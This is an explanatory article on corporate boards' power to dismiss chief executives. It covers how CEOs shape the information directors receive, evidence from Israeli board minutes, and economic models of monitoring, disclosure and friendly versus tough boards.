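# Corporate boards' power to dismiss chief executives who control their information

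## What power does a board have over a chief executive, and who tells it what is going on?

A board of directors oversees a company on behalf of its shareholders and hires the chief executive who runs it from day to day. In a large listed company, the board has around ten members and meets perhaps eight times a year. Most members have jobs elsewhere or have retired. The chief executive works there full time, and the whole staff reports to him or her, directly or through other managers. The board can dismiss the chief executive by a simple vote, but most of what directors know when they vote comes from the chief executive and from people whose careers the chief executive controls.

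*Private information* is economists' term for what the chief executive knows about the company, or about his or her own conduct, that the board does not. *Monitoring* is the board's effort to check the chief executive's decisions and performance, which is separate from its job of giving advice. A board that monitors badly may have all the legal power it needs and still not know when to use it.

### The power to dismiss, and what limits it

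Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the state's *General Corporation Law*, a company's affairs are run "by or under the direction of a board of directors". Shareholders elect those directors, normally from a slate nominated by the existing board, with one candidate for each seat. Spencer Stuart (2025), an executive search firm, studied the annual filings of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, and found that 88% of their boards use majority voting, in which a nominee needs more votes for than against. Holders of a majority of the votes can also remove a director between elections, with or without a reason. The main exception is a board whose members serve staggered terms of several years. Shareholders need cause to remove those directors unless the company's charter says otherwise.

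Chief executives have no such protection in the statute. Officers serve for whatever term the bylaws or the board set, and bylaws typically let the board remove any officer at any time. The *dismissal right* is this legal power to remove the chief executive, whether or not the board knows enough to use it well. On a board of eleven, six directors make a quorum, and under the default rule four of those six can carry a vote. Courts rarely second-guess the decision. Delaware's business judgment rule protects a decision to hire or fire as long as most of the directors had no conflict of interest and the board acted with due care and in good faith.

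An employment contract does not remove the board's right to dismiss a chief executive, but it can make dismissal expensive. Chief executives of large companies commonly negotiate severance, which the company must pay if the board dismisses them without "cause". Their contracts tend to define cause narrowly, for example as a crime or deliberate misconduct, and poor results do not usually qualify. To avoid paying, the board has to prove wrongdoing that the chief executive is well placed to hide, so the chief executive's private information affects the cost of a dismissal as well as the decision.

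Voting control is a harder limit on a board's power. A founder who holds most of the votes, often through a special class of shares, can be dismissed as chief executive and then replace the directors responsible. The board's legal right to dismiss the founder therefore depends in practice on the founder's consent.

The chair is the director who leads the board and runs its meetings, and in the US the chief executive often holds that post too. *CEO/Chair Leadership* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 42% of S&P 500 companies combined the two roles in 2025, against 34% of companies in the Russell 3000, a much broader index. Spencer Stuart's figure for the S&P 500 is 39%, down from 73% in 2004. A chief executive who chairs the board cannot veto a dismissal, but directors who want one have to find a way to discuss it outside the meetings the chief executive leads, and someone has to raise it first.

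Companies try to deal with this through *independent directors*, board members who are not employees and have no material business tie to the company (older studies use the term "outside directors"). They hold 86% of S&P 500 board seats, though their independence does not guarantee that they know enough to act. Where the chief executive also chairs the board, one of them usually serves as lead independent director. According to Tonello, the lead director presides over private sessions of the independent directors, acts as their go-between with the chief executive and has some input on agendas.

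US companies have a single board of executives and outsiders, called a one-tier board. German public companies have two boards. A management board runs the company, and a supervisory board appoints the management board's members for up to five years at a time. Nobody may sit on both, so a German chief executive cannot chair the body that judges him or her. But dismissing a chief executive is harder than in the US, because Germany's Stock Corporation Act requires good cause, such as a gross breach of duty, inability to manage, or a shareholder vote of no confidence. The supervisory board still gets its regular reports from the executives it reviews, who must report on the course of business at least quarterly, but the Act also lets it inspect the books itself.

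### Where directors get their information

Delaware law expects directors to depend on management. The Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records and on information, opinions and reports from its officers and employees. It also protects reliance on outside experts if the company chose them with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the subject lies within their competence. H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance*, part of an open-access law casebook, explains that nobody can expect directors to verify every detail that management presents to them. But a director who knows that a report is false does not rely on it in good faith, and Delaware courts separately impose a duty of oversight, which requires directors to set up a system that reports serious risks to them. Even so, a director who reads a misleading report, believes it and does nothing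 will usually face no liability.

Most of those reports reach directors as *board papers*, the documents and presentations that management prepares for them before and during meetings. The finance department drafts the figures, division heads describe their divisions, and the chief executive can normally read the package before the directors do. Even without lying, managers can shape what a board sees by choosing which measures to include, what to compare them with, and how much of a crowded meeting to leave for questions.

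Control of the agenda matters even before board papers are written, since directors get no papers on a subject that never reaches the agenda. The chair ordinarily sets the agenda, and at about two in five of the largest US companies the chair is also the chief executive. Among Russell 3000 companies that combined the roles and gave a reason, Tonello found that 44% in 2025 considered the chief executive best suited to set the agenda because he or she knew the industry and the company's operations, down from 57% in 2020. That reason is sensible, but combining the roles also lets chief executives choose the subjects on which the board reviews them.

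Directors have little time to make up the difference. In a survey by Spencer Stuart (2024), public company directors reported spending an average of 242 hours a year on their duties, or about six working weeks. Another edition of the survey, undated, put the average at 321 hours, or eight weeks. Both figures are rough because directors estimated their own hours, and those hours have to cover reading and committee work as well as meetings. Low pay does not obviously explain the limited time. *2025 U.S. Board Index* (Anderson, Thornton and Daum, 2025) reports average pay of $336,352 for S&P 500 directors, more than $1,000 an hour on either estimate.

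Directors have a few sources of information that bypass the chief executive. The external auditor, an accounting firm, examines the annual accounts and reports to the board's audit committee. At US listed companies that committee consists of independent directors, and since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 it has been directly responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. It must also give employees a confidential way to raise concerns about accounting. Internal audit, a team that tests the company's own controls, usually reports to the same committee. Stock exchange rules also require directors to meet regularly without management.

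External auditors, internal auditors and private sessions all help directors, within limits. External auditors test samples of records that the company supplies, and because they concentrate on the accounts, they can miss a dangerous product altogether. Internal auditors are often employees who depend on the chief executive or the finance chief for their budget and promotion. Private sessions let directors speak freely but give them no new facts, so directors who have read only the board papers can only compare their impressions of those papers.

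### What the minutes of real meetings record

Researchers rarely get to observe board discussions, and the minutes of US boards seldom record them in detail (Schwartz-Ziv 2017, *Gender and Board Activeness*). Some of the best evidence comes from Israel, where Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, obtained uncensored minutes from eleven companies in which the state held a large stake. The state wholly owned nine of them. The companies had average revenue of roughly $700 million and about 2,300 employees. The 4,758 pages of minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, from one year per company between 2007 and 2009. Schwartz-Ziv coded 2,459 items by topic, what the board did, and whether the outcome matched the chief executive's proposal.

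These boards were formally more independent of management than most American boards, because the law barred the chief executive from serving as a director or chair. But the chief executive attended virtually every meeting. *Does the Gender of Directors Matter?* (Schwartz-Ziv, 2012) reports that the agenda was drawn up one to three weeks beforehand, which left directors limited time to prepare.

Of the 2,459 items, 1,037 (42%) were updates, in which the board received information without making a decision. (One passage of the 2011 paper swaps this total with the number of decisions, but the breakdown by topic supports 1,037.) Updates made up 67% of the items on business issues. After one company lost a major strategic partner, its chief executive kept the board informed about talks with possible replacements, picked one, and announced the choice as an update. The board's only vote was on the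 legal papers, two meetings later.

When boards did decide, they considered a single proposal 99% of the time. They departed from the chief executive's position, wholly or in part, in 2.5% of 1,422 decisions. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013), the journal version, gives the same figure. Many of the 1,422 decisions were formalities, such as approving the minutes of the last meeting, but excluding these raises the rate only to about 3%. On business issues the rate was 1%, or about two of 192 decisions. At the average company, the board asked for further information or an update on 8% of items, with companies ranging from 1% to 21%. The minutes do not always show whether the directors got what they asked for.

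Directors often disagreed in discussion and then voted together, and a chief executive who expects resistance can amend a proposal before the vote. Some of the proposals were presumably good. The votes alone therefore don't show that the directors were simply docile. In 63% of meetings the board asked for more information, took an initiative of its own, or declined to follow the chief executive.

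However, the way the chief executive presented a matter could make a large difference. Two of the boards considered expensive early-retirement plans. At one company, the chief executive gave a total cost without explaining the assumptions behind it, and the board approved the plan almost immediately. At the other, the chief executive set out the direct and indirect costs in detail. Its directors asked which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire to replace them, and they delayed approval until the next meeting. Two cases are too few to generalize about boards, but a chief executive who wanted quick approval might conclude from them that it helps to disclose less.

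Two other boards wanted deep cuts in the annual budget, and one insisted on them. The other approved the budget as proposed after the chief executive told the directors that their intervention verged on a vote of no confidence, in effect daring them to use their right of dismissal or drop the subject.

Boards were most assertive about appointing and dismissing executives, a category that includes deputies and the auditor as well as the chief executive. They took the initiative on 25 of 68 such items, about four times the rate across all items. The minutes record no request for further information on any of the 68, though directors may have asked outside the boardroom, which the minutes don't cover. Among the topics that came up often, directors requested information most on audit, on 26% of items. Audit findings depend less on the chief executive's account than most board papers do. Directors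 may ask more when someone else has given them a place to start, but the study did not test that.

It is hard to generalize from eleven mostly state-owned companies in one small country. Government ministers appointed the directors, who earned $185 to $350 a meeting, and Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect better-paid directors to be more active. But they also note that earlier interview studies of large US companies found the same reluctance to confront the chief executive, which makes it less likely that the low rate of open disagreement is peculiar to these companies.

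Four of the eleven companies replaced, or were replacing, their chief executive during the year. One of these chief executives was young, good at launching projects and finding money for them, and worse at daily operations and relations with employees. The board had been receiving regular operating indicators, but they deteriorated so far that the chief executive stopped reporting them. The directors could have asked for the missing figures at any meeting in the many months before they agreed among themselves that they wanted someone else. Some of them then told the chief executive, who found a rewarding job at another firm. The company publicly announced a voluntary move and thanked the chief executive.

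## What is the right to dismiss worth to a board that learns little?

The Israeli directors whose chief executive stopped reporting bad indicators had the right to dismiss the executive throughout, but for many months it did them little good. Economists treat such a right as an option. A board can use it to replace a chief executive who turns out badly and keep one who turns out well, but it gains only if it can tell which kind it has. In *Transparency and Corporate Governance*, Hermalin and Weisbach (2007) built a model that puts a value on this option.

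### The value of the option

Suppose a company hires a chief executive whose ability nobody knows yet. Ability means the profit they will add compared with an average candidate. It follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ, so about two-thirds of candidates fall between −σ and σ. A replacement comes from the same pool, so they are worth 0 on average. The board later sees a signal, such as a set of results, that equals the chief executive's true ability plus random error. It then decides whether to try someone else.

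A sensible board does not take the signal at face value, because an alarming figure may be mostly error. Let ρ be the share of the variance in ability that the signal reveals, so that a perfect signal has ρ = 1 and pure noise has ρ = 0. The board's best estimate of ability is the signal multiplied by ρ, which pulls it towards the average of 0. Before the signal arrives, the board can expect its updated estimate to vary around 0 with a standard deviation of

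s = σ√ρ

If the board loses nothing by dismissing the chief executive, it does so whenever its estimate is below 0, which happens half the time. In those cases the estimate averages about 0.8s below zero. Averaged over all cases, the right to dismiss is therefore worth s/√(2π), or about 0.4s.

Dismissal normally costs something, in severance, disruption and the pay of a successor. Call the cost c. The board now dismisses only when its estimate is below −c, and the option is worth

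sφ(c/s) − cΦ(−c/s)

The first term is the improvement in ability that the board expects, and φ(c/s) is the height of a standard bell curve at c/s. The second term is the cost the board expects to pay, because Φ(−c/s), the area under the same curve to the left of −c/s, is the probability of a dismissal.

With a dismissal cost of half a standard deviation of ability (c = 0.5σ), the numbers come out like this:

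| Share of variance revealed (ρ) | Spread of the board's estimate (s) | Value if dismissal is free | Value if it costs 0.5σ | Chance of dismissal at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ | 0.399σ | 0.198σ | 31% |
| 0.25 | 0.5σ | 0.199σ | 0.042σ | 16% |
| 0.04 | 0.2σ | 0.080σ | 0.0004σ | 0.6% |

When dismissal is free, going from a perfect signal to one that reveals 4% of the variance cuts the option's value by a factor of five. When dismissal has a cost, the value falls by a factor of nearly 500, because a poor signal pulls every estimate towards the average while the threshold for dismissal stays the same. At ρ = 0.04, the estimate has to fall two and a half of its own standard deviations below zero before the board acts. Dismissals become rare, and the few that happen barely pass the threshold, so each gains the company about 0.06σ after the cost, compared with 0.64σ under a perfect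 signal. In every row of the table, 31% of chief executives are poor enough to be worth replacing, but in the last row the board dismisses fewer than 1% of all chief executives.

In a rough calibration to large US companies, Hermalin and Weisbach take the standard deviation of ability to be $10 million of profit. If a dismissal costs $5 million, the right to dismiss is worth about $2 million to a perfectly informed board and about $4,000 to a board with ρ = 0.04. The $5 million need not all be money spent, because directors may also dread the confrontation. The economist Lucian Taylor has used actual dismissals to estimate how costly boards seem to find them.

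All this assumes that the board knows how poor its signal is. *Biased Monitors* (Hermalin, 2017) studies boards prone to the base-rate fallacy, which means giving too little weight to what was likely before the new evidence came in. In the extreme case, a board with ρ = 0.04 treats its signal as the truth. It dismisses 46% of its chief executives, mostly because of random error, and the right to dismiss is worth about −0.15σ, so the shareholders would be better off if the board did not have it. Hermalin finds that firms can sometimes benefit from milder bias.

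The calculation also assumes that the signal contains only honest errors and that nobody interferes with it, which is not true of board papers.

### When the chief executive can change the signal

Hermalin and Weisbach next let the chief executive inflate the signal, by anything from well-timed announcements to false accounts. If the board knows how much exaggeration to expect, it can correct for it. When it expects profits to be overstated by $3 million, it subtracts $3 million and is left with the signal it would have had anyway, so neither ρ nor the value of the option changes. The chief executive still exaggerates, because the board would subtract the $3 million from an honest report too.

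A chief executive's exaggeration can cost the company money even when it fools nobody. In *Information Disclosure and Corporate Governance*, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008) give the example of a chief executive who boosts orders by offering secret rebates to big customers. Investors allow for this when they value the company, but the rebates still reduce its profits. A more precise signal makes the problem worse, because the chief executive gains more from inflating a number that people trust.

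Penalties for exaggerating help only if they are heavy enough. In Hermalin and Weisbach's example, the company has to compensate its chief executive in advance for both the trouble of exaggerating and the penalties he or she expects to incur. This compensation rises with the penalty until the penalty reaches half the level that would stop exaggeration altogether. It is then about 40% higher than with no penalty, and it starts to fall as the penalty increases further.

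The model assumes that the board knows the chief executive's preferences and costs, so it can work out how much he or she will exaggerate and subtract that amount. Real directors don't know this. Some chief executives have more at stake in this year's figures than others, and some have fewer scruples. A board can then subtract only the average exaggeration, and the variation around that average adds noise to the report. Suppose an honest report would give ρ = 0.25, and unseen exaggeration varies as much as the report's ordinary errors do. Then ρ falls to 1/7. With the same dismissal cost as before, the option's value drops from 0.042σ to 0.016σ, a loss of about three-fifths, even though the board is right about exaggeration on average.

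The board learns less if the chief executives with the most to hide exaggerate the most, because this makes good and bad reports more alike. In the extreme case, the chief executive reports that things are fine whatever has happened. The report may often be true, but the board learns nothing from it because it would have received the same report in any case. ρ is then 0, and the right to dismiss is worth nothing, however easy it is to use. The board should keep the opinion it started with. If it treats each new report as reassurance, it will grow more confident over the years without any evidence.

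Withholding information differs from misreporting it, at least when directors know what is missing. Hermalin and Weisbach use a standard argument to conclude that concealment is unlikely to be a problem when the board knows what information exists. If everyone knows that the chief executive has a certain figure, a chief executive with a good figure will show it. The board therefore assumes that a hidden figure is below average, which gives those with middling figures a reason to show theirs, and so on until only the worst figure is worth hiding. The Israeli case fits this argument badly, since that board had seen the indicators before they disappeared and still took many months to act. The argument does not apply to a problem the directors have never heard of. In that case the chief executive can pass on the good news and omit the rest, and the board can only discount everything it hears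 a little, out of general suspicion.

In these models, whether a chief executive who dislikes risk wants the board's information to be noisy depends on whether the board knows about the noise. If it does, it gives the signal less weight, so the chief executive's reputation varies less. If the chief executive adds the noise secretly, the board still gives the signal full weight, and his or her reputation varies more. Hermalin and Weisbach therefore predict that a chief executive who can secretly control the noise will reduce it. Similarly, they find that, other things equal, a chief executive prefers the riskiest project if outsiders can see which one he or she picked, and the safest if they can't.

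The models behind these predictions assume that chief executives know no more about their own ability than the directors do. But a chief executive who already knows that honest figures would lead to dismissal has every reason to add noise to them in secret, because only an error in the executive's favor can prevent it.

### How success buys a weaker board

So far the quality of the board's information has not depended on who the directors are. In a model that Hermalin and Weisbach published in 1998, it does. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, explain how it works:

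1. The company has a first period of results under its chief executive, and the board updates its opinion of him or her.
2. The board either dismisses the chief executive or negotiates over future pay and over who will sit on the board.
3. The board decides whether to pay for a further signal of ability. The more independent its members are of the chief executive, the more inclined they are to do so.
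4. If the board gets the signal, it decides again whether to keep the chief executive. Then the second and last period's profits come in.

Chief executives enjoy being in charge, and no contract can compensate them for losing that. Any further information the board receives can only raise their risk of dismissal, so they want directors who will not look too closely. They are in no position to ask for such directors after poor results, but good results make them hard to replace, and they can then ask for more pay, a friendlier board, or both.

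In the model, the board gives way mainly on its own independence rather than on pay. Directors start with the amount of independence they consider right, and a small change from that point makes almost no difference to them, whereas each extra dollar of pay costs a full dollar from the start. A chief executive who performs well therefore ends up with a less independent board, even if no one bribes or bullies the directors.

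The option formula suggests another reason why the concession looks small. Suppose good results have raised the board's estimate of the chief executive's ability to 0.5σ above average. A dismissal would now give up that much ability on top of the 0.5σ cost of dismissal, for a total of σ. If the next signal would move the board's estimate with a standard deviation of 0.5σ, the right to dismiss is worth about 0.004σ, a tenth of its value for an average chief executive. The directors are giving up something they don't expect to need, but the model stops after the second period. It therefore leaves out the possibility that the chief executive starts to fail five years later, when he or she has helped to choose the board.

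Some evidence supports the prediction. According to Adams and colleagues, Boone and co-authors (2007) found that boards were less independent where the chief executive had served longer or owned more shares. Baker and Gompers (2003) found the predicted pattern for other measures of bargaining power, but their estimate for length of service had the opposite sign and was not statistically significant. Length of service is an awkward measure in any case, because although success may win a chief executive a compliant board, a compliant board also lets a chief executive stay longer.

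In this model, the directors get the signal through their own effort. The chief executive can affect how hard they look by influencing who sits on the board, but cannot alter what they find. The model is therefore a better description of a board that hires its own investigators than of one that reads what management sends it.

### Why a company might not want a perfectly informed board

Hermalin and Weisbach argued in a 2012 *Journal of Finance* article that shareholders should not want as much information as possible, even if information makes the right to dismiss more valuable. In *Information Disclosure and Corporate Governance* (2011), a summary of that article for a general audience, they write that shareholders must in effect buy better governance from managers by paying them more. Better information helps those deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive, but it harms the chief executive,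 who would usually rather keep the job. Candidates will therefore want higher pay to work under closer scrutiny. Beyond some point, the extra pay costs more than the extra information is worth.

In the 2007 version of the model, Hermalin and Weisbach assume that the chief executive's next salary will be $1 million plus 20% of his or her estimated ability. They also assume that the chief executive is very cautious, and would accept a certain $1 million in place of a coin toss for $10 million or nothing. If dismissal costs nothing, the best signal for shareholders has an error with a standard deviation of $7.71 million, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.63. A perfect signal would add about $0.8 million to the value of the option to dismiss, but about $2.2 million to the chief executive's starting pay.

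This argument does not justify keeping a board uninformed, because a dismissal cost of $5 million lowers the best ρ in the example only to about 0.56, far above the levels at which the right to dismiss becomes nearly worthless. The limit also comes from the chief executive's risk aversion. If the chief executive were indifferent to risk, the best signal in the model would be a perfect one. The argument does imply that laws forcing companies to disclose more than their best level would raise pay and dismissals while lowering profits. Hermalin and Weisbach point out that both pay and turnover rose from the 1990s, as press scrutiny and investor activism increased. That fits the model, though many other things changed over the same years.

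The model also predicts that companies will choose poorer reporting where a chief executive is harder to remove, because the board is less likely to act on the information. If so, poor information and difficulty of removal, the two conditions that most reduce the value of a right to dismiss, will tend to occur together.

A company could limit the damage to its chief executive's reputation by keeping detailed information inside the boardroom, but Hermalin and Weisbach argue that this would not remove all the harm, because directors can act on what they learn in private and a dismissal is itself public. Severance partly insures chief executives against bad news, but full insurance would mean paying them more the worse they did.

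In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, the owners set the quality of reporting when they hire the chief executive, and the board then relies on the same information that the public gets. Hermalin and Weisbach concede that this is literally false at most firms. They defend it by noting that some boards have been given nothing beyond public documents, probably where relations with the chief executive were most hostile and monitoring mattered most. The chief executive can inflate the figures but does not choose which ones the board receives, except in a brief discussion of concealment whose details they leave to later work.

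In a model by Dominguez-Martinez and co-authors, which Adams and colleagues also describe, the chief executive has more control. Only the chief executive can see whether a possible project will make money. The directors see only whether it goes ahead and how it turns out. If they promise never to dismiss the chief executive, he or she will turn down bad projects, but the board gives up the option of finding a replacement. If they dismiss any chief executive who launches nothing, some will launch projects that they know will lose money. The board sometimes does best to tolerate a loss-making project, because the outcome is its only evidence of the chief executive's ability. The directors in this model always see the outcome eventually, but in a model by Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, the chief executive chooses whether to share information with the board at all, and may tell a tougher board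 less.

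## Would a tougher board be told less?

Chief executives who expect the directors to overrule them have less reason to keep those directors informed, so making a board more independent could leave it knowing less. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira 2005, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) models this problem. In the model, shareholders sometimes do best to elect a *friendly board*, one whose interests or ties make it less inclined to act against the chief executive.

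### Why a chief executive might confide in a friendly board

Directors in the model both advise the chief executive and monitor him or her. They do both jobs better when they know more about the company, and they depend on the chief executive for much of that knowledge. The chief executive likes the advice and dislikes the monitoring. Events happen in this order:

1. Shareholders hire a chief executive and elect a board, choosing how independent it will be.
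2. The company faces an unusual decision with many possible projects. The chief executive learns something about which project would suit it. The directors may learn this too, but if they don't, the chief executive decides whether to tell them.
3. The directors gather information of their own and decide how hard to monitor.
4. If monitoring succeeds, the directors choose the project. If it fails, the chief executive chooses, after hearing their advice.

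In the basic version, the directors want the most valuable project, as the shareholders do, but monitoring is a personal burden for them. The burden is lighter for independent directors, because their careers don't depend on the chief executive. The chief executive prefers a different project and also values control for its own sake. A chief executive who loses control may also lose the respect of subordinates and look weaker to other employers.

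Telling the directors more improves their advice. It also makes them more inclined to take over, since they now know enough to choose well. The chief executive therefore discloses only if

value of better advice ≥ added chance of losing control × cost of losing control

A more independent board is more likely to take control once informed, so independence increases the right-hand side. Because boards change slowly, electing a friendly one works as a promise not to monitor too hard.

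Adams and Ferreira assume that a board can't effectively punish a chief executive for keeping quiet, because directors spend too little time at the company to know what to ask for, and because the chief executive sometimes has nothing to tell. Silence also isn't incriminating in the way that hiding a profit figure would be, because the information concerns which project suits the company rather than the chief executive's ability.

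### An example in which independence ends disclosure

Suppose, in a simplified version of the model, that the chief executive's favorite project is worth $4 million less to shareholders than the best one. The directors know things about the market that would add $3 million to any project, but they can apply this knowledge only if the chief executive explains the options. This version also assumes that the directors give honest advice. In the full model they may slant it to influence the chief executive, but Adams and Ferreira note that most of their results hold even if directors don't do this.

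Directors who know the options gain $4 million for shareholders by taking control. Let p be the probability that they succeed in taking control, and let the effort cost them kp²/2, where k is lower for a more independent board. Their best choice is then p = 4/k. A friendly board with k = 10 takes control 40% of the time, and a tough board with k = 5 does so 80% of the time. If the chief executive tells them nothing, both boards leave the decision to the chief executive, because choosing without that information would cost $9 million, more than the $4 million they would save.

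The chief executive values the directors' knowledge at $3 million, whoever chooses the project. Losing control costs him or her $6 million, $4 million from getting the wrong project and $2 million from losing authority.

| | Friendly board | Tough board |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking control if it knows the options | 40% | 80% |
| Chief executive's gain from telling it | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
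| Chief executive's expected cost of telling it | $2.4 million | $4.8 million |
| Does the chief executive tell it? | Yes | No |
| Shareholders' expected loss, compared with the best project | $2.4 million | $7.0 million |

The tough board would cut the shareholders' loss to $0.8 million if it knew what the friendly board knows. Without that information, shareholders lose $4 million to the chief executive's bias and $3 million because nobody uses the directors' knowledge. The best board in this example takes control exactly half the time. It is the toughest board the chief executive will still confide in, and it limits the loss to $2 million.

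The friendly board's advantage depends on how much the directors rely on the chief executive for information. If they have more than about a 74% chance of learning the options from someone else, the tough board is better on average, even though the chief executive never tells it anything.

Isaka (2016), in *When Are Uninformed Boards Preferable?*, extends the argument from directors' independence to their knowledge. Shareholders in his model choose between a board that brings in outside information and one that knows only what insiders know. A weak chief executive may avoid consulting the better-informed board for fear that it will reject the project, but will readily consult the less-informed one. Shareholders can therefore do better with the less-informed board, especially when weak chief executives are common and inside information is valuable.

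### Overruling a chief executive and dismissing one

In Adams and Ferreira's model, the board monitors by taking control of a project decision, and the chief executive always keeps the job. Adams and Ferreira quote the Harvard professor Joseph Bower, who wrote that formally overruling a chief executive is "tantamount to firing" him or her. If so, the model may also cover dismissal. But when the board is deciding whether to dismiss, the stakes, the information and how the board uses it are all different.

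A chief executive usually loses more by being dismissed than by losing control of a decision, and after dismissal gets no benefit from the board's advice. Suppose dismissal would cost the chief executive in the example $20 million. He or she would then tell the directors only if the risk of being dismissed as a result were below about 13%, whereas before, a 50% risk of losing control was acceptable.

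The information that matters for a dismissal is also about the chief executive, so a tougher board discourages disclosure mainly among the weak ones it would want to replace. A good chief executive can safely show such a board strong evidence. Directors can infer weakness from a chief executive's silence only if they know that the evidence exists.

A chief executive shares information with a friendly board because the board is unlikely to use it against them. That tradeoff can be worthwhile for advice, which improves a project even if the board never takes over, but it is less so for dismissal, because the information then has value only if the board acts on it.

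In the previous section's option calculation, with a dismissal cost of 0.5σ, the right to dismiss was worth 0.198σ to a perfectly informed board that used it well. If a very friendly board also learns everything but dismisses only chief executives who are more than two standard deviations below average, its right is worth about 0.043σ to shareholders. A tough board whose information explains only a quarter of the variance in ability does almost as well, at 0.042σ. Friendliness is much more valuable if a little of it is enough to get the truth, since a fully informed board that dismisses anyone more than one standard deviation below average gains shareholders 0.163σ.

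### One board or two

If monitoring makes chief executives reluctant to ask for advice, a company could assign advising and monitoring to different people. Adams and Ferreira use this idea to compare one-tier boards with the two-tier boards of countries such as Germany. In their version of the two-tier system, one board advises and the other monitors, so the chief executive can get advice without giving the monitors more information.

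Suppose the company in the example has friendly advisers and a separate board of tough monitors. The advisers always get the information and add their $3 million, but the monitors have to find it elsewhere. Shareholders lose $0.8 million on average when the monitors find it and $4 million when they don't. If the monitors have an even chance of finding it, the average loss is $2.4 million, the same as with a friendly one-tier board. If outside sources give them a better than even chance, shareholders do better with two boards.

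A one-tier board can still do best. If the chief executive valued the directors' advice at more than $6 million, he or she would share information even with a board that was certain to take control, and shareholders would get the best project every time. Two boards can't guarantee this, because the monitors may not know enough. Adams and Ferreira likewise conclude that, in general, a one-tier board achieves the ideal outcome more often, but where it fails, two boards are sometimes the next best choice. They also find that rules requiring more independence can harm shareholders under a one-tier system but not under a two-tier one.

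The comparison assumes that the advisers don't pass on what they hear. Actual two-tier systems separate the jobs less cleanly, and German executives still have a reason to be careful about what they report to the supervisory board. Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee achieves some of the same separation within a one-tier board.

### Directors who investigate for themselves

Directors can also try to find out what the chief executive knows. Baldenius, Melumad and Meng (2010), in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, divide directors into monitors, who try to uncover the chief executive's information, and advisers, who look for useful facts that the chief executive doesn't have. The number of seats is fixed, so more monitors means fewer advisers. In their model, the chief executive wants to invest more than is good for shareholders. If the monitors find out what the chief executive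 knows, the board can veto an oversized investment, perhaps through an unspoken threat of dismissal. The right to dismiss can therefore influence a decision even if the board doesn't use it.

Shareholders choose the mix of directors and whether the board or the chief executive decides on investments. If the chief executive is only slightly biased, shareholders leave the decision to the executive, and they add monitors as the bias grows. Beyond a certain point, they give the decision to the board. Advisers then become more valuable because the board can act on what they discover, and the best share of monitors drops before rising again.

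A chief executive who can choose the directors sometimes wants more monitors than shareholders do. This happens just past the point at which shareholders would give the decision to the board. Monitors contribute little knowledge of their own, so a board full of them tends to leave the decision with the chief executive, who would rather decide under scrutiny than lose the decision. Baldenius and colleagues conclude that rules favoring monitors, which is how they interpret the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, can help shareholders only when the chief executive's bias is small.

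A chief executive can also keep control by choosing projects that others find hard to understand. In the paper's numerical example, the board normally takes over the decision when the chief executive's bias exceeds 0.17. If the chief executive can increase the range of their private information by 75%, the board may not take over until the bias reaches 0.97. Shareholders can sometimes prevent this by electing a board made up mostly of advisers in advance, because such a board knows enough on its own to want to make the decision.

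In *Biased Boards*, Baldenius, Meng and Qiu (2016) ask whether shareholders should ever want directors who disagree with the chief executive. A friendly board in their model shares some of the chief executive's taste for large investments, whereas in Adams and Ferreira's it is only more reluctant to take control. An antagonistic board wants to invest less than shareholders do, perhaps because its members represent lenders or worry about their reputations. The board always makes the final decision. It investigates first, and if it finds nothing, it asks the chief executive, whose answer it can't check.

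Economists call such an answer *cheap talk*, because lying carries no penalty. Suppose the right size for an investment is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the chief executive has a private hint, good if it points to 1 and bad if it points to 0, that is correct 70% of the time. An unbiased board would invest 0.7 if it believed a report of a good hint and 0.3 if it believed a report of a bad one. The chief executive, however, always wants to invest 0.25 more than the evidence justifies. After a bad hint, the chief executive would like 0.55, which is closer to 0.7 than to 0.3, and so claims the hint was good. The board knows it would hear the same claim after either hint, so it ignores the answer.

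A board that itself wants to invest 0.1 too much would choose between 0.8 and 0.4. The chief executive's preferred 0.55 is now closer to the lower figure, so he or she tells the truth. Shareholders get slightly oversized investments, but they lose less from this than they gain from the board being informed.

Friendly directors investigate less, because they can rely on the chief executive's answer. Shareholders therefore want a friendly board when the chief executive is well informed. When he or she knows little, they want an antagonistic one, and may even choose directors to whom the chief executive won't be honest, so that the directors have to investigate. An antagonistic board can also be best if it can commit to a rule, such as a spending limit, before it asks the chief executive anything, because the right rule gives the chief executive a reason to be honest even without a friendly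 board. All this applies to chief executives with a moderate bias. An unbiased board is best if the bias is very small, because the chief executive is honest anyway, or very large, because the chief executive isn't worth asking.

### When the chief executive decides what to find out

In these models the chief executive already has the information. Often, though, a chief executive must first decide what to investigate, such as which tests to order before proposing a project. *How CEO-Friendly Should Boards With Limited Attention Be?* (Gregor and Michaeli, 2021) finds that in that case a less friendly board receives a more informative report, contrary to Adams and Ferreira.

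Suppose 30% of possible projects would earn $10 million each and the other 70% would lose $10 million each. The chief executive wants as many approved as possible and can choose the test used to evaluate them. A board that wants what shareholders want approves the projects that pass if at least half of them are good. The chief executive therefore picks a test that passes all the good projects and an equal number of bad ones. The board approves 60% of all projects, and the gains and losses cancel out.

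A less friendly board might insist on an expected profit of $5 million, perhaps because its members fear being associated with a failure. At least 75% of the projects that pass must then be good, so the chief executive has to choose a stricter test. The board approves only 40% of projects, but shareholders gain an average of $2 million for each project considered.

In Gregor and Michaeli's model, the directors can also investigate at a cost. The chief executive can't control what they would find, so he or she discourages an investigation by providing a report just informative enough that investigating isn't worth the cost. The directors never investigate, but their ability to do so still improves the report. Even a board that accepts everything it reads may therefore be exercising some control. Shareholders can make the board only so unfriendly, because directors who dislike approving projects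 may prefer to serve elsewhere.

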